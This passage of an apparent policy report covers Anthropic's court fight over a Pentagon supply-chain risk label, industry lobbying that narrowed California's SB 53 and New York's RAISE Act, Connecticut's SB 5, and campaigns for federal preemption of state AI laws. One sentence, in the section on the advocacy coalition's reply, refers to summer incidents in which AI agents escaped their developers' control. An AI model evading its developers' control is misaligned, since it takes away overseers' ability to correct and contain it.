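|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocked all the government's measures | April 8: D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label |
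| Main hearing | July 30 | May 19 |
| Decision | August 27: Anthropic won most claims | September 25: department won, 2–1 |
| Latest known step | Government's appeal of the March order still open in October | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

Lin's first order did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. In August she made the protection permanent. She ruled that Section 3252 targets covert sabotage, so a company's openly stated position in a contract negotiation cannot make it a supply-chain risk. She also found that the department had not seriously considered less intrusive measures, and that the wrong official had written the risk assessment. Regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic.

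Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic lost a separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers. By then the government was discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Lin found these talks hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. But it agreed to hear the case quickly because Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not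 work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen Henderson criticized Hegseth's decision.

In September Katsas wrote for the majority that the Secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution. He considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the Secretary's job. The court found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The split between the courts may be partly due to differences in the statutes' definitions, since Section 3252 refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while Section 4713 refers to sabotage by "any person".

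### How the judges used the associations' briefs

Lin quoted the associations' June brief in her August decision. No judge appears to have quoted an industry association's brief in the copyright cases. She used it as evidence that the label had disrupted contractors across the industry and made them fear similar treatment. This helped establish one element of Anthropic's First Amendment claim, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking. But the government did not dispute that element, and Lin also had Anthropic's own evidence for it.

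The judge did not cite the associations when she interpreted Section 3252. Her conclusions match theirs on less intrusive measures and on pretext, but she had reached similar conclusions in a March opinion, which the associations quoted in June. The associations had not raised the problem that the wrong official wrote the risk assessment.

The D.C. Circuit accepted the associations' March brief in the same order in which it refused to suspend the label. The associations wrote the brief to show that the label hurt the whole industry, but the court described the financial harm as falling on a single company. The April brief gave much more detail about that wider harm, and the majority still ruled for the department.

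### What happened to the restrictions

Anthropic kept both restrictions through the negotiations and the lawsuits. Lin's decision gives a developer some protection for publicly stating a safety commitment and criticizing officials who want it removed, at least while the decision stands, but it does not require the military to accept the commitment. Hegseth's January instruction called for "any lawful use" in every AI contract, so a developer that wants the department's business faces pressure to give up limits like Anthropic's.

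Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts and out of work that other contractors do for it, even though Lin struck down the parallel designation. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, the next developer to insist on restrictions like Anthropic's could lose more than one contract. The associations had warned the judges about this danger to their members' commercial terms. Members can avoid most of it by offering the Pentagon terms without such restrictions.

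## Lobbying on state AI safety laws in California and New York

State legislatures have come closer than Congress to making AI developers' safety commitments legally binding. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California and New York passed three bills on the most capable AI models: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. Trade associations fought both California bills, and the technology industry pressed for changes to the New York bill. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The other two became law after lawmakers removed several duties and cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%. These laws mostly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which the largest developers had already promised to do.

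### How the bills changed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. The Assembly passed it on August 28, 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

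Newsom then asked a working group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly criticized SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report stressed transparency and reporting, and Wiener wrote its findings into SB 53 a few weeks later (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Legislators cut the bill back on September 5 and passed it a week later, by 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

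New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final text, March 2026 |
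|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Same as SB 53 as signed |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yes | From 2030 | **Dropped** | In earlier drafts | No |
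| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Same deadlines, fewer kinds of incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Duty to prevent catastrophic harm | Reasonable care; no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | No | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | **Dropped** |
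| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million | **$1 million** | $10 million, then $30 million | **$1 million, then $3 million** |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety; **contractors dropped** | In earlier drafts | No |

The California details come mainly from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts of New York's law included audits and whistleblower protection.

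Both surviving laws require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. A developer can therefore face a fine for breaking its own rules, even ones that no legislator would have thought to write. But the developer decides what the framework contains, and in California it can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The campaign against SB 1047

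The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, led a coalition against SB 1047. On August 23, 2024, it sent legislators a California Chamber of Commerce *Floor Alert* (2024), which CCIA posted on its own website. The coalition said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could save the bill, and attacked several of its clauses:

- **Liability.** Developers would answer for harm done with models that other people had built from theirs. The coalition compared this to making an engine designer guarantee every car that anyone might build around the engine.
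- **Shutdown and customer checks.** Developers would need a "kill switch", and cloud companies would have to identify customers who might be training a powerful model. The coalition predicted that customers would leave American cloud providers to protect their privacy.
- **Vague standards.** The definition of critical harm was so broad, the coalition said, that it took in automated phishing as well as weapons of mass destruction.
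- **Thresholds.** By using computing power and cost to decide which models to cover, the bill would miss dangerous models that were cheap to train.

TechNet and Chamber of Progress had opposed the bill since its early committee hearings. On August 28, Chamber of Progress and seven other organizations, including Engine, NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto it (Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024)). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked for a veto.

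CalChamber's coalition also argued against the bill by pointing out that many of its members had signed the voluntary White House commitments. In that 2023 agreement, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and a seventh company promised to have outside experts test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the six companies named here promised to publish safety frameworks and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

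SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases was similar to the promise companies made in Seoul. The main difference was that a court could have decided what counted as unreasonable, whereas companies judge their own compliance with the Seoul limits. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

OpenAI opposed the bill in its own name, in a letter dated August 21 (OpenAI (2024)). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of China. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

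Anthropic instead sent legislators a letter headed "Support If Amended". It asked them to stop the state from penalizing developers before any harm had occurred, to rely on the threat of liability afterward, and to include fewer detailed requirements. Wiener amended the bill on August 15. A month before the veto, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version created "real incentives" for companies to plan for foreseeable risks. Anthropic still had concerns about some of the auditing rules but thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

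### SB 53 and the clauses its opponents attacked

Opponents had more effect on the text of SB 53. On August 21, 2025, when the bill still required audits, BSA opposed it in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. BSA said audits would expose trade secrets and were premature because auditors had no agreed standards for AI. It also complained that an employee who opened a model's weights by mistake would trigger an incident report, and warned that publishing detailed safety plans could give criminals "a roadmap".

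BSA's worry about a roadmap applied to safety frameworks, which OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the most important members listed in its letter, had already published voluntarily. The bill also let developers redact anything whose publication would endanger security. BSA's point about audits was stronger, since nobody had yet settled how to audit a frontier model, although the audit requirement would not have begun until 2030.

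Fifteen days after BSA's letter, a much narrower version of Wiener's bill appeared. The table compares the opponents' requests with the result. The last four requests come from a joint letter that CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote after the September changes. The three groups thanked Wiener for the improvements and said they would oppose the bill unless he made more.

| Request | Who asked | Law as signed |
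|---|---|---|
| Remove independent audits | BSA | Granted |
| Narrow the definition of a reportable incident | BSA | Granted |
| Fix the definition of "dangerous capability" | BSA | Merged into "catastrophic risk" |
| Do not require detailed public safety plans | BSA | Refused, but with simpler disclosures |
| Cover risky models from smaller companies too | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Basic duties only |
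| Leave whistleblowing to existing law | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Refused |
| Allow 60 days to fix a violation before a fine | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Refused |
| Drop quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Refused, though developers can propose another schedule |

Legislators narrowed incident reporting more than BSA's example called for. BSA had complained about accidental access to a model's weights, but under the final law even deliberate theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. By July 2026, BSA itself was proposing in its letter to the Senate that developers report stolen weights.

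The joint letter reversed an argument the industry had relied on a year earlier. In 2024 CalChamber's coalition warned that SB 1047 would hurt startups. In 2025 CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that SB 53 required too little of small developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had built a powerful model while still fairly small, and Newsom's working group, which had advised against thresholds based on a company's size. This was good evidence, but a rule covering small developers would also have suited large ones, which would otherwise bear the main duties alone.

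The three associations relied on the working group selectively. They objected to special whistleblower rules because existing law protects people who report illegal acts, and they considered illegality a clear standard. The working group had identified that standard as a problem, since a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. It suggested that lawmakers consider broader protection.

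Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the cuts (Anthropic (2025)). It told legislators that the bill would formalize what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did. It said that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to "dial back" their safety programs to compete. Anthropic has joined TechNet, though possibly after the endorsement, and its position conflicted with TechNet's. But the bill no longer required audits, so supporting it added little to Anthropic's existing commitments.

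OpenAI was less direct than it had been in 2024. Neither it nor any other frontier developer appears on the committee's list of registered opponents, which consists mostly of associations. BSA, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet asked for amendments. OpenAI instead argued in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* that a patchwork of state rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored it. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* counted OpenAI among the bill's opponents.

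### New York follows California

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected in a memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments addressed her objections by borrowing much of SB 53, including its revenue threshold.

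Some of the changes were unwelcome to developers. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), and large developers will pay for the oversight. The office can later tighten reporting requirements without a new vote in the legislature.

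### Did lobbying cause the cuts?

There is unusually direct evidence that opposition changed SB 53. In an official account, Assembly committee staff who had worked on the bill wrote that legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns." They listed the changes, which included removing audits, reducing the fine and excluding contractors from whistleblower protection. BSA had asked for some of the same changes in a letter two weeks earlier.

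But the opposition also dealt with others besides Wiener. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, which gave Wiener a strong reason to accept them. Newsom's office may have been passing on the industry's objections, or it may already have had the same objections.

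The working group's academic advice does little to explain why SB 53 lost its audit clause. The group had emphasized independent evaluation, and the committee's staff noted that the clause matched the group's recommendations. The group's advice also leaned against the revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million. Raising it helped mid-sized companies, although the joint letter had asked for the opposite. The group's advice better explains why SB 53 focused on transparency in the first place.

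The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 followed Anthropic's requests more closely than those of a trade association. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, explained that developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. This was the main change Anthropic had wanted. Wiener also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, removed the threat of perjury charges, and replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard.

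Critics other than Anthropic also contributed to the amendments. Calvin credited conversations with academics and open-source developers, and one change protected anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model. Still, TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* gave Anthropic much of the credit. CalChamber's coalition insisted that nothing could fix the bill, so Wiener had little reason to negotiate with the coalition.

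The veto is harder to explain. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. CalChamber had made almost the same argument in an alert five weeks earlier. Newsom also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the alert had ended with a similar figure.

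Newsom could have heard these points from many others. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation. Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, opposed it. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems" in its design after the August amendments. Newsom also rejected the associations' argument that California should leave the subject to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

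Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 suggests that the size of the covered models was not his only concern about SB 1047, since SB 53 also leaves out models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The bills differ much more in what they require. SB 53 omits the shutdown capability, customer checks, audits and duty to prevent harm, all of which companies or their associations had attacked. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds after receiving the working group's report, but industry opposition to the stricter duties is at least as good an explanation.

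The evidence from New York links lobbying to the cuts in general but not to particular clauses. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' desire for stronger rules. New York does not appear to have published anything like the California committee's list of concessions. Hochul may also have wanted consistency with California, a goal that would have produced most of the same changes.

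The associations ask for consistent state laws, and consistency helped spread their earlier success. In California, opponents had won a lower fine of $1 million and the removal of audits. When Hochul aligned New York's law with California's, New York adopted the same fine and also left out audits.

Lobbying expenditures do little to settle the matter. Companies and associations that lobby in California report their total spending each quarter and list the bills they worked on, but do not have to say how much they spent on each. A company that lobbied on SB 53 and a dozen privacy bills would report one sum for all of them. New York's reports have a similar limitation.

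### Are the objections right?

The associations most often complain that every state will write different rules. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). His count covers all AI legislation, including many bills unrelated to frontier models. California's and New York's frontier safety laws are now very similar. Their deadlines for incident reports differ, but a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's ordinary one.

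The best argument for a national rule is that the cost would rise if many more states passed frontier laws with their own definitions. Sponsors answer that Congress has not passed a national rule. SB 53 allows for one by letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal standards that are at least as strict. It also bars cities and counties from writing their own frontier AI rules, one of the changes made in response to opponents, which should reduce the patchwork those opponents complain about.

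The associations' vagueness objection was stronger against SB 1047 than against its successors. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary test in negligence law, as Calvin noted, but judges and juries have had centuries to work out what it means for drivers and doctors, and they have never applied it to a developer whose model helps someone make a weapon. CalChamber asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if some risk remained. It probably could, since reasonable care does not require eliminating all risk, but no developer could know in advance how much risk was acceptable.

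CalChamber overstated developers' liability, however. Its alert claimed that they would be responsible for "any potential harm" from models built on theirs. Eight days earlier, Wiener had clarified that a developer was liable only if its own model had caused or materially enabled the harm. If a criminal could have done the same damage without the model, the developer would not be responsible.

Companies that publish their models' weights had a more legitimate worry about SB 1047. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot stop people from removing the safeguards, and a person who spent less than $10 million doing so would have had no duties under the bill. The original developer could still have been sued if its model had materially enabled harm. A company such as Meta might have responded by publishing fewer models, which would have hurt startups that build on them. This is a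 stronger argument about small businesses than the claim that the bill regulated startups directly, since few startups spend $100 million training a single model.

SB 53 avoids nearly all of this because it mainly requires developers to disclose what they do. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet still called its fine excessive, arguing that a company might owe $1 million for a paperwork error. But $1 million is the maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. The companies that face the fine have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would be less than 0.2% of that. A company that decided to ignore its own safety framework would probably worry more about its reputation than about the fine.

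### Connecticut's law in 2026

The associations had defeated AI legislation in Connecticut twice before, with help from Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat. A bill died in 2024 after he threatened a veto. In 2025, senators removed a ban on algorithmic discrimination to try to win his support (News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*), but that bill also died after another veto threat.

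In 2026 the legislature passed SB 5, which covers chatbots, hiring software and social media as well as frontier AI. Its main rule for frontier developers forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report such risks internally. These requirements are narrower than those in California's or New York's law because they do not require developers to publish a safety framework.

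CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress all testified against the bill in March, according to the Connecticut General Law Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026). CCIA (2026) said that terms such as "frontier developer" were broad enough to cover customer-service chatbots and workplace software. That is hard to believe of "frontier developer", because the term depends on enormous computing power. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association also objected to the whistleblower rules, but acknowledged that they applied to "a small subset of advanced AI developers" (CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*). CCIA's complaint was more plausible for the bill's definition of an AI companion.

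In April the Consumer Technology Association asked Connecticut to wait and see how the California and New York laws worked before adding its own (CTA (2026)). Waiting for evidence is reasonable, although the group had opposed the California law when legislators were considering it. The association also argued that companies that build AI models often cannot see how customers use them. That objection applies to hiring software, but much less to a rule about how a developer treats its own employees.

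Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026) reported that Connecticut's Senate passed SB 5 by 32–4 and its House by 131–17. NetChoice (2026) asked Governor Lamont for a veto on May 6, mainly because of the provisions on chatbots and social media, and CCIA asked for one the next day. NetChoice also called the bill's definition of catastrophic risk unconstitutionally vague, though it closely resembles the one in California's SB 53. NetChoice added that its views did not necessarily represent those of all its members, so members such as Amazon, Google and Meta did not have to say whether they opposed protecting their own employees who report catastrophic risks. Anthropic had listed similar protections among SB 53's merits.

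Lamont signed the bill on May 27 (Morrison Foerster, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, 2026). The associations' arguments had changed little since 2025, but the bill now included limits on children's use of social media and planning for a program that would let companies test AI products under relaxed rules, both of which he wanted. The associations' influence in Connecticut had depended heavily on Lamont's agreement, which they no longer had in 2026.

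## The campaign for a federal law overriding state AI rules

While the associations fought state bills one at a time, they also asked Congress to take AI regulation away from the states. They got furthest in summer 2025, when a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules reached the Senate floor in President Trump's budget bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order. In 2026 two House members proposed requiring federal audits of the largest developers in exchange for taking away some of the states' power to regulate those developers. Democrats won both chambers that November, and by early December none of the three leading bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws.

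### Ceilings and floors

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is known as preemption. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it preempts. Courts can also infer preemption, for example when a company cannot obey both laws at once. A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, and a federal agency can do so only with authority from Congress.

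A federal ceiling bars states from setting stricter rules, while a federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious AI incidents within a week, a deadline between New York's 72 hours and California's usual 15 days. A ceiling would override New York's deadline, while a floor would leave it in place and override only California's.

A moratorium stops states from regulating and doesn't replace their rules with a federal one. Trade associations prefer a ceiling or a moratorium because, under a floor, their members must still follow every stricter state law. Floors also cause arguments about which law is stricter. For example, if one state requires faster reports and another requires reports on more kinds of incident, neither law is clearly more protective.

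### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans wanted to pass the bill under a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to budget matters, so they tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the revised text still put $42 billion at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

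Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress objected to the moratorium. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) recounts that Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, tried to save it by negotiating a five-year version with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn gave up on the compromise and co-sponsored the amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment on July 1.

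The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and the House approved it 218–214, according to Inside Privacy.

Blackburn, a Republican senator, told MeriTalk that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. NetChoice had campaigned against that bill, and by helping to stop it, the industry had given her a reason to protect the states' rules.

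### An executive order and its limits

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to override state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed again. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for leftover broadband money.

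The order could not repeal state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law either.

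In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI law that relies mainly on notices to the public. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law, but no court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had signed the original with reservations and legislators had already postponed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change. Still, a lawsuit can lead a state to drop a safety requirement that it might have defended successfully in court.

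### The trade offered in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered safety disclosures, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In exchange, the draft would bar states from regulating AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

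ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the draft and said the association looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Four days before the draft appeared, a dozen congressional aides had returned from a three-day trip to Austin, Texas, paid for by the ITI Institute, a nonprofit linked to ITI. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The group included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip, Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors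 of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force. House rules generally limit organizations that employ lobbyists to paying for one-day trips, which may be why the Institute sponsored the trip instead of ITI.

The trip can hardly have shaped much of a 269-page text that came out four days later. It probably helped ITI more afterward, because the subcommittee's lawyers would advise on any changes to the bill and ITI's members had just spent three days explaining their business to them. Shaw doesn't report what anyone said about preemption in Austin, so the trip shows that ITI had unusually good access but not that this access changed the bill.

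In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on those developers for transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI and set terms for their own purchases.

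The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

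### What the associations asked for

The associations agreed that Congress should override state AI laws, but they asked for it in different forms. In November 2025, as Republicans were seeking a second chance to pass a ban, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. ITI, NetChoice, SIIA and TechNet endorsed Cruz's AI framework, which called for preventing a patchwork of state rules. In its July 2026 letter, BSA was willing to accept a few federal duties for frontier developers if preemption came with them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than any other organization, according to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026).

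These efforts complemented one another, whether or not the associations planned it. CCIA supplied a number for lawmakers to quote, ITI got to know the staff, and BSA offered terms that a cautious senator could accept. The shared endorsement of Cruz's framework is better evidence of coordination because four associations put their names to the same document.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, presents preemption as a national competitiveness issue. When the White House published its framework, Schruers said it "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" and warned that rules "not calibrated for risk" could face legal challenges, Broadband Breakfast reported. On this view, conflicting state laws slow the spread of AI, reducing the country's growth and tax revenue.

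Wagener's estimate depends almost entirely on that last step. About $561 billion of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national income, so the estimate implies about $3.3 trillion of additional output over the decade, nearly 1% of the country's total. AI could plausibly add that much, but it is much harder to believe that state laws would otherwise prevent it, and the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers only federal savings, so it also leaves out any harm the state laws prevent.

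The associations' better argument, which needs no forecast, is that the strictest state's rule can end up governing people who had no vote on it, because a developer usually releases the same model in every state. A rule about how a company trains or tests a model is especially hard to confine to one state. This supports a national rule on frontier AI, but gives much less reason to override state laws on hiring software or deepfakes, which a company can follow state by state.

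### The coalition's reply

Twenty organizations responded to the industry in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Five people signed as individuals, among them Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Public Knowledge, which also signed, had filed on the AI companies' side in the copyright cases.

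The coalition asked the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI instead of leaving companies to write their own. It also wanted independent auditors to examine models both before internal use and before release. Finally, it asked Congress to set minimum standards, saying that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signers accepted that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but said that companies decide how far such promises go.

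The summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, gave the coalition a strong reply to Schruers on urgency. If the danger is immediate, a rule that applies now in California is more useful than a better one that Congress may never pass. But the coalition did not answer the complaint about cost. Fifty different sets of state additions to a federal floor could be expensive to follow, especially for smaller developers. The coalition's first request partly addresses this problem, because a strict federal standard would give states less reason to add their own rules.

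### OpenAI, Anthropic and the developers' split

OpenAI's position is close to the associations'. *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI was pushing to stop states from passing their own AI laws, the industry's top priority in Congress. OpenAI had already made the argument about a patchwork of rules in its 2025 letter to Newsom.

Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The New York Times* that June that a ten-year ban was too blunt, given how fast AI was changing. But he also said that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws once Congress adopted one. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore disagreed mainly about timing, since OpenAI wanted to remove state rules as soon as possible and Anthropic wanted the federal rule first.

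The gap widened in 2026. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the transparency laws and chip controls Anthropic had supported were "not enough". But Anthropic still belonged to ITI when Oxman praised preemption that month, and also to TechNet, so its dues helped pay for lobbying on both sides. Anthropic left ITI in September over chips.

A statement signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Nate Soares, among others, accused Anthropic of weakening its own safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", as quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones, but the frontier bills cover only companies training very large models, which limits how many small rivals they could hurt.

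### The campaign groups

Both camps also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. A few wealthy donors can use a super PAC to back whomever they like, while a trade association has to keep together members with opposing political loyalties.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation and a single set of national rules. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, which Anthropic backs, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

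| Group | Main backers | Money announced | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|
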